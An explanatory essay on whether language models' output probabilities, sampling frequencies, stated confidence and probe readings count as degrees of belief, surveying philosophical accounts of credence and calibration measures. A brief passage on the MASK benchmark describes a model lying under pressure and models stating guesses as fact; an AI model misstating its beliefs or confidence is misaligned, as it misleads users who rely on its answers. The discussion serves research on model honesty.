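# Whether token probabilities and internal states of language models amount to degrees of belief

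## What is a credence, and what confidence signals does a language model give?

A credence is a degree of belief, or how confident someone is that something is true. Philosophers usually write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so a person who thinks rain tomorrow is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute probabilities, and researchers who test them often describe one of these probabilities as the model's confidence in a claim. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that this description attributes credences to the models and that the theoretical basis for doing so is unclear. Whether the description fits depends partly on what a credence is, which philosophers dispute, and partly on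 where the numbers come from.

### Belief, degrees of belief and propositions

We mostly talk about belief as all or nothing. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes every time she drives to work, but she would not stake it on fusion. If she reads about new obstacles in reactor design, she may become less confident that fusion is viable but still believe it. Saying only that she believes these things leaves out how confident she is in each and how her confidence changes.

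Degrees of belief also help with an old puzzle about lotteries. If a fair lottery has sold a million tickets, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that some ticket will win, but those beliefs can't all be true. A credence of 0.999999 that any given ticket will lose, however, is compatible with a credence of 1 that one of them will win.

People believe propositions, either fully or to a degree. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, which can be true or false and can be put in many different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* gives the example of an English speaker and a German speaker who both believe that the earth is round and would express that same belief in different sentences. The encyclopedia's *Formal Representations of Belief* sets out the standard view, on which a proposition is the set of possible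 worlds, or ways things could be, in which it is true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" pick out the same set, so anyone's credence in one is also a credence in the other. A language model assigns its probabilities to pieces of text rather than to propositions.

### How a language model produces text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's first layer turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Further layers update each vector to include information about the surrounding text. These vectors are called hidden activations, or hidden states, because they are neither input nor output, but anyone with the model's files can record them.

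From the last of these vectors the model computes one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words that could follow "So long and thanks for". At a temperature of 1, logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities.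 Because the same logits can give such different probabilities, a probability from a language model means little unless we know the temperature.

The program writes text by drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the end of the input, and repeating. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers on different runs. As the temperature approaches 0, the program in effect always takes the most probable token.

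The logits depend on the model's parameters, which are set by training in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on an enormous body of text. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the toy example the next word is "all", so a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 (using natural logarithms), while a probability of 0.08 would have given a loss of 2.53. The resulting pretrained model, also called a base model, is good at continuing text and has had no other training. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, and then, often by reinforcement learning, make it more likely to produce the kind of response people prefer.

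### The four confidence signals

Suppose a researcher uses four methods to measure one model's confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The mathematics magazine Plus uses the same city as an example and says that any good model can name capitals correctly.

| Confidence signal | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and reads the probability of "Yes" as the next token | 0.72 |
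| Sampling frequency | Asks for the capital of Australia 100 times and counts the runs that answer "Canberra" | 78 of 100 |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model to write down how confident it is | 95% |
| Probe reading | Feeds the model's hidden activations into a small classifier | 0.85 |

The output probability comes directly from the softmax, so the model need not write anything. Some of the remaining 0.28 goes to "No" and some to tokens that don't answer the question, such as "The". To account for this, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, divide the probability of the affirmative token by the combined probability of the affirmative and negative tokens. If "No" had a probability of 0.18, their formula would turn 0.72 into 0.80, but the Canberra example uses the raw figure. Researchers also apply the method to a model's own answers by showing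 it an answer and asking whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, named the resulting probability P(True).

Answers of several tokens also need a rule for combining the token probabilities. Multiplying them makes any long answer look improbable; for example, fifty tokens at 0.8 each come to about 0.00001. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead, so an answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6 rather than the 0.36 that multiplication gives.

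To measure the sampling frequency, Pal and colleagues draw 100 answers at temperature 1, have a second model judge which of them agree with the answer at temperature 0, and take the share that agree as the confidence. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which presents a test of short factual questions, describes the same procedure but groups answers more crudely, by matching their text. Grouping matters because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" should count as one answer. In the hypothetical case, the other 22 runs mostly produce "Sydney". We have no reason to expect 0.78 and 0.72 to converge with more runs, since the model accepts or rejects a claim in response to one prompt and gives a name in response to the other.

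Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is part of the text the model writes, so the model generates "95%" token by token like any other words. OpenAI's prompt calls for a best guess and a percentage. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) also tried five verbal labels running from certain to no idea, and a format closer to a bet, in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and a pass scores nothing. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, so answering scores better than passing only when p is above two thirds.

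A probe takes more work. The researcher puts many questions to the model, grades the answers, and records the hidden activations that go with each, typically at the last token of the prompt. She then fits a small classifier to predict the grades from the activations. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) the classifier has the form

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the vector of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting chooses w and b so that p comes out high where the model answered correctly and low where it did not, and the researcher checks the result on questions that she kept out of the fitting. For Canberra, a value of 1.73 for w·h + b gives the reading of 0.85. Some probes have a different target. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether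 the model's sampled answers would disagree with one another, which is not the same as predicting whether an answer is right.

### Scoring a confidence signal

One question isn't enough to judge a confidence signal. Canberra is the capital of Australia, so the stated 95% is the signal closest to the truth, but a model that wrote "95%" after every answer would score just as well on this question. Researchers therefore test signals over many questions and score them on two separate properties.

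Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 75% of the answers to which it assigns 75% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever scale it uses.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is a perfect score. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Suppose a model gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which four are right, and five with a confidence of 0.6, of which two are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. The choice of bins makes some difference. Kim and Kang use ten of equal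 width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of predictions.

The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

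The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The average over the ten answers is 0.225. A signal that was always 0.5 would score 0.25.

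If we replace every confidence in the example with 0.6, the overall share of right answers, the ECE falls to 0 because 60% of the answers are correct. But the AUROC drops to 0.5, since every answer now has the same confidence, and the Brier score worsens to 0.24. Something close to this happens with real models. On 842 questions put to models from the Qwen2.5 family, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had about half the calibration error of sampling agreement (0.033 against 0.068), largely because it stayed near the overall rate of right answers. But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well and had a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Reporting only one of these measures can therefore make either signal look better.

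### Why it matters what a model believes

Good scores on these measures would be enough for someone who only wants to know when to trust an answer. But much of the interest in model confidence concerns honesty, which good scores alone don't establish. Keeling and Street cite a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty in language models by comparing a model's statement with its belief. It treats accuracy separately, as a comparison of the belief with the facts. The test asks a question once with a neutral prompt, to find out what the model believes, and again with a prompt that pressures it to deceive. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital is wrong but honest if it believes this, and lying if it believes the capital is Canberra but says Sydney under pressure. Evans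 and colleagues give a simpler definition, that an AI is honest if it believes whatever it states, which *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) criticises as too simple. Both definitions depend on there being a fact about what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

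The strength of a model's belief also matters, most obviously when the model has to choose between answering and admitting that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA. One declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The other declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The second model guessed where the first declined to answer, and readers cannot tell that an answer is a guess when the model states it as fact.

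"Overconfident" can mean that a model's confidence exceeds its success rate, which anyone can check by grading its answers. It can also mean that the model expresses more confidence than it has, which we can check only if we know its credence. In the Canberra case, the model's stated 95% is accurate if its credence is 0.95 and exaggerated if its credence is 0.72. A user who sees only "95%" can't tell which is true, and a researcher with all four numbers is not much better off until she knows which of them, if any, is the credence.

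## What would make a state of a model a degree of belief?

Philosophers disagree about what a credence is, so they would look for a model's credences in different places. Some define a person's credences by the choices she makes. Others think credences are states in her head that cause those choices, and still others think they are ordinary beliefs about probability. Almost all of these philosophers had human beings in mind, so their views take some work to apply to the four Canberra figures, which include the output probability of 0.72 and the stated confidence of 95%.

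### Bets and preferences

Frank Ramsey, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", described the degree of a belief as roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows which road is right and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. How far he will walk to ask depends partly on how sure he is. If the right destination is worth r to him, the wrong one is worth w, and the longest detour he would accept costs him c, then his credence that he has the right road is

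p = 1 − c/(r − w)

Suppose the right destination is worth 10 more to him than the wrong one. If he would give up at most 2 to make a detour, his credence is 0.8. If he would give up at most 4, it is 0.6.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined credences in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false. On his account, your credence in the proposition is the price at which you would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket. Money is an awkward measure because a dollar matters more to some people than to others, and Leonard Savage's later theory does not use it. In Savage's theory, as Keeling and Street summarise it, an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes. Carrying an umbrella, for example, leads to one outcome if it rains and another if it doesn't. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts obey certain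 axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences. One axiom is that her preferences are transitive. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that when two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states do not affect which one she prefers.

The theorem shows that such a person chooses as if she had these credences. It leaves open whether she has anything more than that, and Ramsey seems to have changed his mind about this. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

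If credences come from choices, none of the four Canberra figures is a credence. Ghosh and colleagues' betting format comes closest to measuring one. A researcher could vary its penalty for wrong answers and infer a credence from when the model passes, but only if the model is trying to score points. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k and passing scores zero, answering beats passing when the credence is above k/(k + 1). A model that named Canberra at a penalty of 3 and passed at a penalty of 4 would then have a credence between 0.75 and 0.8.

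In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein think that this rules out the usual methods. We can get honest credences from people by paying them $1 minus the Brier score of the credence they state. Someone with a credence of 0.72 expects about 80 cents if she states 0.72 and about 75 cents if she states 0.95, so she does best by telling the truth. A language model can't receive the money, and we don't know whether it would care about money if it could. Reinforcement learning rewards models by changing their parameters during training, which is different from offering a trained model something it wants. Herrmann and Levinstein also argue that models show too little behaviour to interpret. This argument is weaker now that models work as agents and make long series of choices.

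Offering a bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) discuss cases in which a person's credence in a proposition differs from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. For example, you might be fairly sure that you will fall asleep by midnight, but much less sure that you would if you had bet a month's salary on it. A similar problem can arise with language models, because the offer of a bet is part of the prompt from which the model computes its answer.

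Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to any definition of credences in terms of preferences. They describe a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences about it. He may be almost certain which mountain he is looking at, yet he would not care to bet on it, or on anything else. If such a monk is possible, credences can exist without preferences. Defenders of preference accounts can reply that his credences are the ones that would guide his choices if he started to want things. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, which we understand through its place in our theory of rational belief and decision rather than through a definition.

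Having credences but no preferences, as the monk does, is stranger for a person than for a machine. A pretrained model might well contain a great deal of information about the world and have no preferences, and a preference account would then imply that it has no credences. Treating credence as primitive allows the model to have credences, but gives a researcher no rule for deciding whether a particular credence is 0.72 or 0.95.

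### Interpreting the whole system

David Lewis thought that people's behaviour helps determine what they believe, but he considered much more evidence than bets. Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, including his history and what causes what inside him. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. A principle of charity requires her to give Karl the beliefs and desires that we would have had in his place. Those beliefs and desires must also satisfy a principle of rationalisation, which means they make sense of his behaviour as an attempt to get what he wants. Karl's credences are the ones in the interpretation that fits best overall.

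An interpreter of a language model could use all four confidence signals, including hidden activations, but no single signal would be the model's credence. To decide whether 0.72 or 0.95 is closer to that credence, she would look at what else the model does, such as whether it sends a tourist who wants to see the Australian parliament to Canberra and whether it corrects a user who calls Sydney the capital. The answer could be a range if several interpretations fit equally well.

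Charity is harder to apply to a model than to Karl, because we have some idea what we would believe if we had lived his life but very little idea what we would believe if we had read a large part of the internet and done nothing else. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis called the original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic" because it treated Karl as if he were the only one of his kind. A language model's kind isn't obvious. We could compare it with other models or with the people whose writing it learned from, and the two comparisons might favour different interpretations.

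### States that cause behaviour

Keeling and Street distinguish two ways of understanding credences. Behaviourists regard them as formal constructs derived from preferences, as Savage did. Mentalists regard them as real psychological states that, together with desires, cause people's actions. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean this literally, and in the mentalist sense.

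Keeling and Street argue against two ways in which the researchers might be speaking loosely. The first is that "the model is 75% confident" is shorthand for a probability that one token follows others. But researchers attribute confidence in propositions about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, not in propositions about tokens. The second is that the researchers mean only that they can get a useful, well-calibrated number out of the model. Keeling and Street reply that many of them want to build honest models and worry that a model could be calibrated by imitation. That worry makes sense only if the number is supposed to match a confidence the model really has.

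This is convincing for research on honesty, but less so for engineers who only want to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. They could call the number a "reliability score" and it would serve their purpose just as well. Keeling and Street concede that some researchers may not mean their attributions literally.

The case for the mentalist reading is that these researchers collect stated percentages and count repeated answers, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. The researchers also expect to learn something about how a model processes information from its confidence, which they couldn't learn from a construct derived from its choices. But this is evidence about what researchers mean. If models have no credences, every such attribution is false, even when researchers mean it literally.

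Keeling and Street consider an argument that models have credences. It is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept that something exists because it best explains what we observe. They set aside models' descriptions of themselves, because models are trained to imitate people, who do have credences, and look instead at what models can do. Given only text, a model can move around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Perhaps it can do this because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. The argument also assumes that a state's role in a system makes it a credence, whatever the system is made of, and that computational states can play that role.

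Keeling and Street think the inference is hasty, because the model might succeed by picking up statistical patterns in language. But statistical learning is how the model acquired the ability, and what it learned may include a state that keeps track of the layout. Herrmann and Levinstein make a related point against people who say that a model can't know anything because it only predicts text. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, and we still track the truth in some domains because doing so helped, so we can't infer how a system does something from what it was trained to do.

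Probes give somewhat better evidence. They can often classify sentences as true or false from the model's hidden activations, so the activations must contain information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this information might not belong to a belief, because the probe would work just as well if the model had desires whose strength correlated with truth. That is possible, but it's hard to see why training would produce desires that correlate with the truth of sentences about penguins and capital cities. Keeling and Street also point out that a belief-like state need not come in degrees, which is the more serious problem. A probe of the kind in the Canberra example turns any activation into a number between 0 and 1, so a reading of 0.85 doesn't show that anything in the model comes in degrees.

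On this evidence, Keeling and Street seem right that credences in models are plausible but unproven. If mentalism is true, a model's credence is whichever internal state plays the right part in causing its behaviour. Only the probe, among the four signals, is designed to detect such a state directly. The other three could still be evidence of the state if it helps cause them.

### Beliefs about probability

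Perhaps a credence is a belief whose content includes a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived would then believe that the probability that it has is 50%. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends a version of this view in which the probability is evidential, meaning the degree to which the evidence supports the proposition. The probability can't be an objective chance, because the package has either arrived or it hasn't. It also can't be the person's own credence, because the definition would then be circular.

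The view that probabilities are part of what we believe makes it easy to explain complicated thoughts. For example, you might think it is 50% likely that your package has arrived if it is at least twice as likely that the mailman is back from vacation as that the post office lost the package. On this view, that is one belief with a long content. Otherwise, we seem to need a special attitude for every such thought. The view may also explain why it is irrational to be 75% confident in a claim and 75% confident in its negation, since the two beliefs contradict each other. That explanation works only if our everyday notion of probability obeys the mathematical rules, and Lennertz does not try to settle whether it does.

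Lennertz is most concerned by an objection about evidence that is conclusive but hard to interpret. In the example, Amy knows that her package arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. Arithmetic determines the answer, so she knows that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. But she hasn't done the calculation, and a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that Amy doesn't believe that the probability is 50% but accepts it to decide what to do, much as you might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land.

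We could then say that accepting a probability is enough for having a credence, or that Amy has no credence of 0.5 and only acts as if she did. Lennertz leaves both options open, but each has a drawback. If acceptance is enough, credences are again whatever guides our choices, which brings the view close to Ramsey's. If it isn't, we have to deny that Amy has the credence nearly everyone would say she has.

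If Lennertz is right, stated confidence is the most natural signal to use with a language model, because "I'm 95% sure" includes the number in its content. The model wouldn't need an internal quantity of 0.95, just as it doesn't need 400,000 of something inside it to believe that a city has 400,000 inhabitants. But it would have to believe or accept what it wrote, which depends on whether language models can have such attitudes.

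### Truth as the standard of belief

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that some models can have beliefs and others can't. They reject the argument that models must have beliefs because they know many facts and knowing something involves believing it. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

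Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but they count a state as a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness. Imagining something also represents it, but isn't held to that standard. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen, whereas nothing is wrong with merely imagining it.

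Some argue that a purely pretrained model has no beliefs, and therefore no credences. Such a model learns to match the distribution of tokens in its training text, so its internal states are correct insofar as they help with that. The model may build up a picture of the world because doing so makes text easier to predict, but if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the false picture would count as correct by this standard.

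Further training can change this. If people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness, and training favours the internal states that lead to truthful answers, truth can become part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera could have a similar effect, by making a model's states responsive to what is in front of the camera. Training text chosen for its truth could also have this effect. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

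One objection concerns training on human ratings. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the standard may be agreement with raters. Suppose most raters thought Sydney was the capital of Australia. Training would then favour "Sydney", and the state behind that answer would be defective if its purpose was truth but would be working properly if its purpose was approval. Its purpose seems to depend on whether we go by what the developers intended or what the training actually rewarded. These differ much less when a program can check the answers, as in arithmetic.

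The argument about pretrained models faces an objection from evolution. Natural selection didn't select human brains for truth as such, yet Hofweber and colleagues count human beliefs as beliefs. They could reply that a part can have its own function within a larger system. Hearts evolved because they helped animals reproduce, and a heart that doesn't pump is still defective. But then a state in a pretrained model might have the function of tracking the truth about capital cities, because tracking it helps to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues would have to show that truth is merely useful to the pretrained model in a way that it wasn't merely useful to our ancestors. Their example of the false but simpler picture doesn't show this, since false beliefs can help animals survive too.

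Once a model has beliefs, they propose to measure the strength of each by comparing the output probability that the model assents to the proposition with the output probability that it dissents. They also say that a stronger belief should be harder to give up when new evidence counts against it. On their view, comparing assent and dissent in a pretrained model would produce a number but not a credence, so a figure of 0.72 could be a credence in one model and not in another purely because of how developers trained the two.

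### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein put more weight on what a state does than on what it is for. They look inside the model because researchers can record its activations, alter them and rerun the model from the same point, which nobody can do with a person. They propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

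Accuracy means that the state should usually be right about things the model ought to know. If the state is a credence, it should be high for truths and low for falsehoods, and do well on a measure such as the Brier score. This matters because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs so well. But accuracy on a test set isn't enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth there. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier re-examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained to recognise true sentences. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

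Coherence means that credences should at least roughly obey the rules of probability. If a model's credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia is 0.72, its credence that Canberra is not the capital should be near 0.28, and rewording the sentence should change neither. The state must also exist for combinations of claims, so a method that measures credences in "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough to make a state a degree of belief, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe might be about as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

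Uniformity means that one decoding method should work across subjects. For a graded state, the scale should also be the same across subjects, so that 0.8 means the same for geography as for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic criterion, and it seems less essential than the others. A model that stored its confidence about cities and numbers in different ways might still be confident about both, even if that confidence were hard to measure.

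Use means that the state should help determine what the model writes, as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. If researchers alter the state that seems to represent its belief that umbrellas keep people dry, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the state. A credence should pass a finer test, in which changing it by degrees changes behaviour by the right amount. In Ghosh and colleagues' format, for example, answering has a higher expected score than passing only when the credence is above two thirds. If a model maximises its expected score, lowering its credence from 0.8 to 0.7 should not change its choice to answer, while lowering it to 0.6 should make it pass.

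The use criterion makes it hard to identify an output probability with a credence, because the probability is the result of the computation, not something the model used to reach it. A sampling frequency has the same problem, since it exists only once someone has run the model many times. A probe reading comes from a state that the model might use, though the probe can't show that the model does use it. A stated confidence also starts as output, but once the model has written "95%", those tokens are part of the input for everything it writes next.

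## Can the probability of words become a credence in a proposition?

We need a rule to derive a credence from the output probability of 0.72 in the Canberra example. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle. The most obvious rule doesn't work, because a model's credence in a proposition can't be equated with the probability it gives to a sentence expressing that proposition. The rule's failures explain why researchers ask models yes-or-no questions instead.

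### The probability of a sentence

To find the probability of a whole string, we multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. For a string w₁ … wₙ after a prompt x, this chain rule is

P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each added word multiplies a string's probability by at most 1, so adding words never makes the string more probable. Suppose a model answering "What is the capital of Australia?" has a 0.6 probability of starting with "Canberra" and then a 0.05 probability of continuing with "is the capital of Australia". The full sentence has a probability of 0.03. "Canberra" alone expresses the same proposition but is twenty times as probable. The geometric mean that Kim and Kang use reduces the penalty for length, but not the penalty for unusual words.

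Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named the problem that arises when different wordings of one answer have to share a total probability of 1. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A person picks the whirlpool bath because it is the only sensible option. A language model also gives probability to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which aren't on the list, leaving less for "whirlpool bath".

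A model can even give a false answer a higher probability than a true one. Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3, a pretrained model from 2020, for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A." The second ranking was wrong because people write "Canada" far more often than "U.S. of A."

To correct for this, they divided the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a science test, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another set of science questions. The score may help in choosing answers, but it isn't a credence, because it measures how much the question raises the answer's probability and can exceed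 1. For example, if a question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100.

Choosing the best answer is also easier than measuring confidence in it. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures competition between wordings as the total probability of the options' unlisted wordings. This competition can't change the winner if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "Canberra" has 0.6, "Sydney" has 0.2 and everything else has 0.2. Even if everything else meant Sydney, Sydney would reach only 0.4. But the total probability of all wordings of Canberra could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

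Adding up the probabilities of every wording of each answer would not remove the effect of what people choose to write about. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite evidence that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. The wordings that say a banana is green could therefore have a higher total probability than those that say it is yellow, even in a model that would answer questions about bananas correctly.

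True statements also compete with each other. "A computer is not an airplane" is true, but "airplane" is only one of thousands of words that could truthfully follow "A computer is not". Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, found that a small pretrained model gave it a probability of 0.0055 there, and about 0.00003 after "A computer is". They correct for the number of plausible alternatives with

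p′ = σ(log(p/(1 − p)) + C)

where σ is the same squashing function that probes use and C is the entropy of the most probable tokens, a measure of how widely the probability is spread among them. They report corrected values of 0.58 and 0.001. The formula and the entropies they give (3.97 and 4.11) actually produce about 0.23 and 0.002, but the contrast is large in either case.

The corrected number estimates whether a word is an acceptable continuation, so "airplane" and "banana" can both score highly after "A computer is not". This is an improvement, since two true statements no longer have to share a total probability of 1. But an acceptable continuation can be false, and the corrected numbers don't behave much like credences. Richardson and colleagues tested twelve pretrained models on pairs such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "A Golden Retriever is not a dog". Depending on the model,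 the corrected probabilities favoured accepting exactly one statement in only 16% to 23% of pairs.

### Three bridge principles

Most of these difficulties come from having the model write the proposition. If we instead put the proposition in the prompt and ask whether it is true, the answer can be short even when the proposition is long or unusual. Suppose we ask a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and it assigns these probabilities to the next token: "Yes" 0.50, "yes" 0.10, "Sure" 0.05, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.12, and 0.08 to everything else. Keeling and Street consider three principles, which give three different credences.

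| Bridge principle | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Additive | 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Normalised | 0.65/(0.65 + 0.15) | 0.81 |

The simple principle is arbitrary because it counts only "Yes", although "yes" and "Sure" also affirm the proposition. The additive principle includes them, but it still counts every irrelevant token, such as Keeling and Street's "triangle" and "Basingstoke", against the proposition. If a model gave such tokens a total probability of 0.3, its credence that Fincher directed the film could not exceed 0.7, and neither could its credence that he didn't. The normalised principle avoids this by comparing only the probabilities of affirmations and denials.

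Hofweber and colleagues defend the same ratio under the name Minimal Assent Connection. They let AS be the set of all sequences of tokens that assent to a proposition, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and DS the set of all sequences that dissent from it. Then

as(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), summed over every s in AS

ds(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), summed over every s in DS

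cr(p) = as(p)/(as(p) + ds(p))

They could have avoided the sums by making the model answer only "yes" or "no", but that would mean changing the prompt or the model, and they want a definition that applies to any model as it is. For practical work, they suggest counting only "yes" and "no" as an approximation. In the *Fight Club* example, this gives 0.50/0.65, or 0.77, instead of 0.81. They leave it to experiments to determine how close the approximation is for a given model.

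Adding up the probabilities of the longer sequences takes some care. The sum can't include both "Yes" and "Yes, he did" as openings of an answer, because the probability of "Yes" already includes every answer that starts with it. Reading only the first token would also count "No doubt about it" as a denial. Classifying complete answers could fix both of these bookkeeping problems, though it would be laborious.

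The definition also leaves open whether a model's credences are coherent. The shares for assent and dissent add up to 1 for a single question because we divided by their total. But if we ask a separate question about the negation, the credences in the proposition and its negation may not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues think a definition of credence should allow this, since a believer can have incoherent credences.

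### Hedged answers

Keeling and Street reject the normalised principle, mainly because of answers like "Probably". The answer "triangle" can be ignored because it expresses no attitude to the proposition, but "Probably" does express one, so it can't be ignored for the same reason.

Including "Probably" is difficult because the word has its own probability and also expresses a degree of confidence. In the example, counting "Probably" as a full affirmation gives (0.65 + 0.12)/0.92, or 0.84. If we take "Probably" to mean 70% confidence, and count 70% of its probability as assent and 30% as dissent, we get 0.80. But this method treats a plain "Yes" as 100% confidence, and people often say "yes" when they are less than certain.

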